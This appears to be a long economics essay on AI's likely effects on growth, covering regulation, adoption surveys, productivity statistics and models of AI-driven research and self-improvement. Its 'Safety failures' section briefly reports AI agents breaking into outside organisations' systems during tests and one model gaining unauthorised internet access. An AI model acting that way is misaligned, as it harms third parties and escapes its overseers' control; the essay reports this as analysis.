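One reader, discussing *Heretical thoughts on AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that such rules hurt when an economy grows by 2 or 3% a year but would hardly matter at 20 or 30%. This assumes the fast growth is already happening. If a third of the economy didn't grow, the rest would have to grow by 30 to 45% a year for the whole economy to grow by 20 to 30%.

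The other reply, in LessWrong's *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, was that the chip industry could drive faster growth by itself, by around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year or by around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. Sales of AI hardware have grown very quickly since then, but much of the recent increase in memory sales came from higher prices, which do not count towards real GDP. The industry also needs electricity, which comes from one of the sectors Dourado was worried about.

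### Safety failures

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one of them gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back.

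A pause in training doesn't reduce the supply of models that customers already use, and it may even free some chips to run them. Withholding models matters more. If the best models of late 2026 are never released, the billion instances would have to be copies of weaker ones. Developers could still use the stronger models themselves, so a few companies might benefit from abilities that the rest of the economy could not buy.

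A fault in a model that firms already use could also force them to switch it off. Suppose AI has raised output by 10% and every firm has to stop using it for a week. If output returns to its old level for that week, the firms lose about 0.2% of a year's output. They would lose more if they had dismissed the people who used to do the work. Using models from several developers would reduce the risk, but would cost more to set up.

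The effect on demand is harder to measure. Anderson said in November that health systems were "deeply concerned" about using agents for high-risk work. He did not link this concern to the break-ins, and hospitals already had reasons to be cautious, so his remark is weak evidence that the incidents changed what hospitals buy. Cancelled contracts or tighter limits on what agents may access would be much stronger evidence.

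In court, Nippon Life cited OpenAI's own report on one of the break-ins, according to Kalish. The report described OpenAI's agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life says contradicts OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words. If judges accept such arguments, a failure in a test could make developers more liable for what their ordinary products do, and they might pass the cost on to customers or restrict what the products can do.

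### Do profits and rivalry wear the rules down?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect incentives to weaken most restrictions on AI. They argue that governments would have strong reasons to allow AI that could replace most workers, because it would be so valuable, and that states would not want their rivals to gain a military advantage. Better algorithms would also make limits on training harder to enforce, because developers would need less computing power. They therefore think AI rules will resemble nuclear arms control rather than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

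Their main historical example is England's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself. The government banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and many skilled workers left anyway. By the 1840s the bans were plainly not working, and the government repealed them.

Supersonic flight is a counterexample. The US banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered its repeal until 2025. Faster flights would have been worth far less than the new machinery. The ban was also easy to enforce, because everyone under the flight path can hear a sonic boom. The US lost no military advantage by keeping the ban.

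Rules on AI partly resemble both cases. No licensing board can stop a patient from privately asking a chatbot about a rash, but a pharmacist will not fill a prescription that the chatbot writes. England's bans also applied only to foreigners' use of the machines, not to English mills, so the bans' failure is better evidence about keeping AI from other countries than about the rules a country applies to its own hospitals.

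Rivalry between states may also protect only some uses of a technology from restriction. During the Cold War, the US built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but after the late 1970s its power companies ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades, because of both regulation and cost. Competition with China similarly gives the US a reason to develop powerful models and build data centres, but little reason to let AI prescribe routine medicines or to allow blocks of flats in suburbs.

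The argument from profit is also weaker for frozen models, because Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind AI that could multiply output many times over. A 10% gain in output would still be worth trillions of dollars a year, but most of it would come from office work that the law already allows. Getting the rest would mean overcoming opposition from doctors, lawyers and homeowners, who have strong reasons to defend the rules that protect them.

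Governments have recently both loosened and tightened legal limits on AI. Utah set aside some of its rules for Doctronic, and the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, under which a state could license a company's AI to diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case. If the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get a provisional licence. But earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and more states have banned AI therapists than have let AI prescribe.

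Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's effects. Even a delay would reduce the annual growth from a one-off gain. If legal changes spread a 10% increase in output over twenty years instead of ten, the increase would add half as much to growth each year.

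## What do the adoption and productivity data show so far?

There are few legal limits on using AI for most office work, and people have used generative AI for it since late 2022. In trials it usually makes individual workers faster, sometimes much faster. Yet most firms report no effect on their productivity, and AI's clearest effect in US economic statistics is company spending on data centres. People still use AI for only a small part of their work, so the modest gains so far could mean that the benefits have barely begun or that they will never be large.

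### Individual workers

Studies of AI on single tasks consistently find gains, as Soto, Thieu and Allen note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents, who resolved about 15% more problems an hour when an AI tool suggested replies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals to write press releases, short reports and similar documents, and those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time. Both studies used models older than GPT-4. Merali's 2025 trial found an 81% gain in paid work per minute with newer models.

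In early 2025, by contrast, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The 16 programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They knew their code so well that the models could add little, and the programmers spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting them. Dubach (2026) points out that they still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

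METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed all the data together and found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving.

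The true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those who did held back some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose the tasks in the trial were three quarters of the programmers' work and AI cut the time for them by 6%, but it halved the time for the quarter they held back. The total saving would be

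0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 50% = 17%

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people for reasons unrelated to AI. METR considers the second trial only very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were 3 times the speed and, depending on the question's wording, 1.4 to 2 times the value.

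AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value, because people use it for things they would otherwise not have done. For example, a researcher might spend 38 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary research and the other two with an AI agent, building a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 58 hours without AI, so the researcher seems 45% faster. But if the dashboard is only as useful as three hours of ordinary research, the week's work is worth only 2.5% more than 40 hours of ordinary research.

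Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's staff, who know how wrong the programmers' estimates were in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

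### From workers to firms

A large gain on one task can become a small gain for a firm. If writing code is 30% of a programmer's work, the middle of Dubach's range, and AI halves the time it takes, the programmer saves 15% of the week. If programmers earn a fifth of the firm's wages, the firm saves 3% of its labour. If only half of them use AI regularly, it saves 1.5%. If half the saved time then goes into waiting for other departments or building unwanted features, the gain falls to 0.75%.

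An executive would struggle to notice a gain that small, since a firm's sales per employee often change by more than that from year to year. This may partly explain the results of the largest survey on the subject. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, worked with central banks and a university to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. But 89% of the executives said AI had not affected sales per employee in the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected the number of employees.

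Light use is another explanation. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. If AI doubled what someone got done in those hours, their output for a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. The three years also began when ChatGPT was new, so for most of that time firms had only models far weaker than those of 2026.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years, about half from higher output and half from having fewer employees. US executives expected 2.25%, or about 0.7% a year. The middle task-by-task estimate is a 9% increase in output per worker once firms have put AI to full use and added capital. The US executives' three-year figure is a quarter of that, so the two would be consistent if the gains came steadily over about 12 years.

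Firms have become better at predicting how many of them will use AI, though they may not be able to predict what they will gain from it. TechInformed describes a US government paper that compared firms' expectations of AI use with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

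### Why the adoption figures differ

Estimates of the share of US firms that use AI range from about a fifth to more than two thirds. The figures in the table come from surveys and payment records that count different things.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, reported by TechInformed | April to June 2026 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 21% |
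| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Census survey, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Allen | November 2025 | People who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Ramp's customers that paid for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms in four countries that use any of several kinds of AI | 69% |

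Weighting by employment makes a large difference because most firms are very small. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 55 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the employees work for a firm that does. In the Census data, weighting by employment raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, according to the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals with an even higher rate. That survey may count someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email as a user, while an owner who answers a survey for the firm may not know about it.

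Survey wording also affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). It now asks about AI used in any business function. Ramp, the payments company, had complained that the old wording was unclear about uses such as sales chatbots and AI-assisted programming. With the new question, the share of firms reporting AI use was between 17 and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

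The most recent figures come from Ramp, which looks for payments to AI companies in the records of more than 85,000 US businesses. This method doesn't depend on how respondents interpret a survey question, but it misses free tools and accounts that employees pay for themselves. Businesses that choose Ramp probably also adopt other new technology early, so the Census figure is the better guide to US firms as a whole. Adoption among Ramp's customers ranges from 80% in the information sector to 33% in hotels and restaurants.

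### How much they use it

A firm counts as an adopter whether it has one chatbot subscription or thousands of agents. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve paper by Carollo and colleagues, reports that more than 40% of US workers use AI at work but only about 10% use it every day. Companies tend to use AI in a few departments, such as IT and marketing, and seldom in research and development.

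AI use is uneven across firms, according to Ramp's spending data. Among firms that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, while the top 10% typically spent $813 and the top 1% $9,568. Spending is rising quickly. An earlier reading in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put the median at $11.38 and the top 1% at $7,449.

These amounts can be converted into hours of work by an AI agent. At list prices, the Claude Fable 5.2 agent from the earlier cost estimate would cost about $16 an hour. A billion such instances would supply about 209 hours a month for each of the world's 3.5 billion workers.

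| | Spending per employee per month | Agent hours it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm that pays for AI | $15.70 | 1 |
| Top 10% | $813 | 50 |
| A billion instances, shared among all workers | $3,400 | 209 |
| Top 1% | $9,568 | 584 |

The typical firm that pays for AI therefore buys less than a hundredth of the AI it would have available in a world with a billion instances, while a few firms already buy more than that amount. These few come closest to showing what such a world would look like, but they are unusual, and some probably sell AI products and use most of their tokens to serve customers. Many firms also use cheaper models or subscriptions, which provide more hours of AI use for the same money.

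### Building data centres

Spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone uses the AI productively. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose US cloud companies increase their spending on data centres by $100 billion, of which $60 billion is for imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so GDP rises by $40 billion, even if the chips stand idle. Spending the same amount the following year would keep GDP at the higher level but add nothing further to growth, and spending less would reduce growth.

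In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate for that quarter, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

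Most of that contribution disappears once imports are subtracted. The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs mostly US workers, so AI investment as a whole probably added something. But consumer spending, which grew at a 3.8% rate, raised GDP much more. House building shrank, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres.

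Soto and colleagues added up spending on software, computers, data centres and power facilities from the start of 2025 to early 2026, and subtracted net imports. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth, but the amount varied greatly from quarter to quarter. They include office computers and software that have nothing to do with AI.

金融界 reports that Carollo and colleagues expect investment related to data centres to reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion, over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. They expect about half of it to go on imports, so if such spending rose from 1% to 2% of GDP in two years, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. This small but useful boost would end when the spending levelled off, so lasting gains have to come from what people do with the data centres.

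### Productivity

If AI makes people more productive, output per hour should rise. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so productivity growth has only returned to normal after an unusually slow period.

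Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. The task-by-task formula also gives a small gain of 0.25 to 0.4% by mid-2026. That is about 0.1% a year since ChatGPT came out, too little to explain most of the 0.8-percentage-point rise in productivity growth. However, measured productivity may understate the gains while firms are still investing in new ways of working (the J-curve).

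The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is the most promising exception. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has long grown faster than the rest of the economy on this measure, but the latest rise is also above its own average of 7.7% a year since 2010.

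The sector employs 1.8% of US workers but produces roughly 5.5% of GDP, so growing 6 points faster than usual adds about 0.3 points to economy-wide growth in output per worker. That is more than the formula's estimate for all uses of AI.

But part of this growth may come from selling AI rather than using it. The sector includes data centres, which need few staff. If an operator doubles the number of chips in a building and rents them all out, its measured output per worker roughly doubles, even though nobody does their job any better, because it needs hardly any more staff.

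Comparing many sectors helps separate the two effects. Soto and colleagues grouped US industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per hour grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, professional services and information, but it had also grown faster there before generative AI. The gap had not clearly widened by July 2026. Many programmers work in professional services rather than the information sector, so a broad gain from coding agents should eventually appear in professional services too.

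### Jobs

Employment data provide somewhat stronger evidence that AI has had an effect. Carollo and colleagues cite a study of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to 金融界, their employment fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. For example, if the number of young programmers dropped by 10% while the number of older ones grew by 7%, the relative fall would be about 16%. Firms seem to have reduced hiring rather than dismissed existing staff. Beginners may be easier to replace because they do more simple, standardised tasks, while experienced staff know things about the firm that nobody has written down.

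AI may not be the only cause of the fall in young workers' employment. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Comparing age groups within an occupation removes only some of this effect, because most new recruits are young and any hiring freeze reduces the number of young employees first.

The fall is also too small to show up in total employment. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce and a quarter of them have highly exposed jobs, a 16% fall would remove about 0.3% of all jobs, and some of those people would find other work. According to the BLS, hours worked in US businesses grew by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output grew by 2.6%. Firms using AI instead of hiring could explain this, but so could slow growth in the supply of workers.

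If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they may later run short of experienced people. Soto and colleagues warn that young workers would lose the chance to learn on the job. A shortage would matter with frozen models because they need experienced people to check their work.

### Slow start or low ceiling?

Small effects so far are compatible with very different long-run effects. Korinek and colleagues' figures imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of US work in mid-2026. The table applies the low and high inputs from the task-by-task estimates to that share of work, and then to all the work for which AI would eventually be profitable.

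| | TFP gain so far | Eventual TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| High inputs | 0.5% | 13% |

Although the eventual gains differ by a factor of eight, the gains so far differ by less than 0.3% of output, which is too small for national statistics to detect reliably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then revised the rate to 4.9% a month later, which raised its estimate of output per hour by 0.3%.

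Ten times as much use may not bring ten times the gain. Firms generally start with the tasks where AI helps most, so later uses may be worth less. But most still use AI within procedures designed for people, and better procedures could make each use worth more. The models have also improved. The first METR trial used models from early 2025, and the executives were looking back as far as 2022, so neither can show what the agents of late 2026 would do.

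Companies increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about their productivity, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). This is weak evidence that AI has raised productivity, because investors have rewarded companies that seem to be ahead in AI.

The heaviest users could provide much better evidence. If firms that spend thousands of dollars per employee each month do not become more productive than similar firms over several years, AI's effect on productivity probably has a low ceiling. But such firms may already have been growing faster, so a fair test would have to choose the heavy users at random. Suppose researchers gave each employee in one group of firms 209 agent hours a month, the amount each would have with a billion instances, and gave none to another group. If yearly growth in output per employee typically varies by 20 percentage points between firms,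 the researchers would need about 250 firms in each group to detect a 5% gain reliably. With 50 employees per firm, the agents would cost about $500 million a year at list prices, or 0.05% of what the world now invests in AI chips and data centres.

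## Could research done by AI remove the limits?

AI could affect the economy much more through research than through existing office work, because everyone can use the same new idea. Reviewing a contract benefits one firm, but every manufacturer can eventually use a method that makes solar cells 10% cheaper. Research on AI itself could also produce models that make fewer mistakes or learn on the job, so the assumption of frozen models would no longer hold. AI's greatest research successes so far are in mathematics, where they have had almost no economic effect. AI also speeds up the work of AI developers, though probably not enough yet for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

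### What the proofs have added to output

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. The proof has no readable version. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

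Another result looks more useful, because AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method takes about n^3 operations to multiply two matrices with n rows and columns. By 2024, mathematicians knew that about n^2.37 was possible in principle. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved that the exponent can be as low as 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that human researchers have since reproduced this result. In November, OpenAI released a second proof, formalised in Lean, that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is a thousandth of n^3.

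But these expressions leave out a constant factor, which is huge here. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October release, notes that the proof shows faster methods exist without constructing one, and that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Rafael Pass then constructed an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), but he describes it as "galactic", meaning that it would be faster only for absurdly large matrices. If the constant were a million, the new method would be faster than the usual one only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size would fill the memory of about 250,000 H100 chips. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

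Neither proof has added noticeably to output. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true. The ability to find such proofs may be worth more than the theorems, since engineers can use similar methods to show that a program or chip design has no errors of a given kind. Pure mathematics also sometimes becomes useful much later. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when it became the basis of modern encryption.

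### From an idea to a product

Most inventions need physical tests before anyone can sell them. If a drug takes two years for choosing a molecule and eight for trials, approval and setting up production, AI that chose the molecule instantly would only cut the total from ten years to eight. AI could help more by choosing better molecules. If one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

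The evidence so far suggests that AI helps most when experts can judge its suggestions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites studies which found that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and at firms that know the field well enough to reject false leads. AI can also open up new areas of research. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, biologists did more research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown.

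Even in fields that need no laboratory, the work of judging results can limit research. Suppose a million of the billion instances each wrote one paper a week, and each paper took three experts five hours each to review. Reviewing them all would occupy about 375,000 experts full time.

Instances could do some of this work. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct, though not whether the theorem is worth knowing. Most sciences have no equivalent tool for checking results.

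Knowledge also does not grow in proportion to the number of papers. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. The threefold difference may be partly because productive scientists adopt AI sooner.

### Ideas get harder to find

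Even if people could review and test everything, research would still face diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easier ideas first. A standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, can be written as

growth rate of technology = k × R / A^b

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, k is a constant and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the US, doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25%, which implies that b is about 3.1. Once technology is twice as good, a further 1% improvement then takes 8.6 times as much research.

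Frozen models could still produce a sizeable gain. Suppose, only as an illustration, that they did 30% of research, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts and for free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.43 if scientists kept their present tasks and 2.04 if they moved to the tasks AI didn't do. If TFP would otherwise have grown by 1% a year, it would be about 4 to 8% higher after ten years and eventually 12 to 26% higher, in addition to the roughly 10% gain from using AI for every exposed task. Growth would then return to its old rate. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which end in 2030, research has a small effect.

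Simple models like this one also assume that many weak researchers can substitute for an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the implausible implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of such work it does with a given amount of computing power. If no instance can recognise a promising research direction, a billion instances would still depend on people for that step.

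### When AI improves AI

AI research could escape some of these limits because a developer can use a better algorithm within days, without building a factory or running a clinical trial. The improved AI can then help find the next algorithm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. Their condition is

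r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. They estimate that r is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.

The other two numbers, c and e, depend on the scale used to measure AI's abilities. The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On this scale, c is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The number e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

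No one has measured e directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The table shows the same calculation for other evidence, assuming for simplicity that every gain came over the same 16 points.

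| Evidence | Gain | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Value of technical workers' output, METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | 2 to 4% |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | 4 times | 9% |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 8 times | 14% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 9.4 times | 15% |

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The eightfold increase is in lines of code, and eight times as many lines does not mean eight times as much progress. Research effort includes the chips that run experiments as well as the researchers' work, so it rises by less than the researchers' productivity.

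At 9% a point, the loop amplifies progress but doesn't sustain it. If researchers made algorithms 10% more efficient, the better models would help find a further improvement about 56% as large, and each later improvement would be about 56% as large as the one before. The total gain would be about 24%.

The average may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would average 19% a point, which is above the threshold. There are signs of such an increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a test of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But models still did badly on complex debugging.

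The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that were right and research effort only tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the Anthropic estimate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In its model, progress would accelerate if AI could fully automate the research, even with a fixed number of chips. The evidence still makes self-sustaining progress in late 2026 unlikely, but the margin is much less certain than comparing 9% with 15% suggests.

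### Chips, data and people

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has also published interviews about what might slow such research. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and so had 900 times as much mental labour. The company would get extra chips to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

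The researchers considered how much faster one of their past projects, which had lasted at least a month, would have gone, and then how much faster AI would progress overall. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, though they were very uncertain. Even 20 times is far less than the 900-fold increase in mental labour. If the relation between the two is a power law, each doubling of mental labour speeds up progress by only 7 to 36%.

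Most of the five researchers interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. AI labour would help more with small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time, but some methods work only at large scale. The researchers disagreed about how much AI could save by planning experiments better. One thought people already choose experiments well, while another thought a few experiments produce most of the value and AI might pick more of those. The interviewers found all five through their own contacts and consider them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

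Later data support the concern about chips. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other research, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They add that some new algorithms help only in larger training runs, so progress could slow if developers stopped buying chips. Good data may also run short, especially for work where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right.

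Improvements to one part of a system can also run out. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing power needed for training. If AI reduced the computing power needed for one step to zero, training would need half as much in total, and the gains would stop until someone improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also think AI may improve quickly at work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at messier work. AI could then prove many theorems without getting better at handling the building-supplies distributor's invoices.

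Time is also a limit, because some steps must happen one after another. Epoch AI argues in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this could postpone very rapid progress. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises how long each round of the loop takes. If developers need three months to train and test a new model, for example, they can complete only four rounds a year, however many instances help.

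### A model in which growth explodes

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get much more dramatic results from a model of the whole economy. The model includes research on chips and other technologies as well as AI software. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research and more chips. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

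In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists calculate that growth would eventually explode if AI did just 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Current models can help with far more than 13% of tasks, but the calculation counts only tasks that AI does in place of people.

The 13% also depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out weak links. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, making AI work 100 times as plentiful cuts its share of costs from 13% to about 0.15%, and adding more does almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but frozen models would soon stop taking over new tasks. Even above the threshold, growth might take many decades to become very fast.

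Chips could be a stronger source of acceleration than software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* judges that once AI can do all the research, better software alone would have about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. But the feedback loops that involve chips take longer, because memory factories and power stations take years to build.

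### Would a billion current instances meet the condition?

Frozen models cannot meet the condition, because it requires each improvement to produce more capable models. If developers could use the instances to train successors, meeting the condition would depend on how much more research a better model does, not on the number of copies, because extra copies of the same model provide only a one-time increase in research effort.

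That increase could be valuable. If the instances kept research effort on AI at twice what it would otherwise have been, and r equals 1, algorithms would eventually become twice as efficient as they would have been without the instances. This would add 4.5 points on the capabilities index. Better models would in turn increase research effort, raising the gain to about 6 points if each point added 4% to effort, or to about 10 if each added 9%. Ten points is more than half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

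But unlike the copies in Forethought's scenario, the instances would compete with experiments for chips. Running even 10 to 60 million frontier agents would take all the world's AI chips, leaving none to test the agents' ideas. A developer that wanted the fastest progress would therefore run fewer instances and keep many of its chips for experiments.

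## How fast could the economy grow, and would GDP show it?

A billion frozen instances working in the US might raise GDP by 4 to 8% by 2030 and by roughly 20 to 50% in the long run. These figures come from putting plausible inputs for current AI into a recent economic model. Growth could reach 4 or 5% a year while firms adopted the instances, and would then fall back. In another model, growth exceeds 20% a year, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks and the world invests far more in it than it does now. GDP would include much of the gain but leave out most of what people did with AI at home.

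### GATE

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's simulation of AI investment and growth. Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Like Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, GATE measures AI work in digital workers, and the number of them on a task depends on how much computing power the task gets.

Output is

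Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

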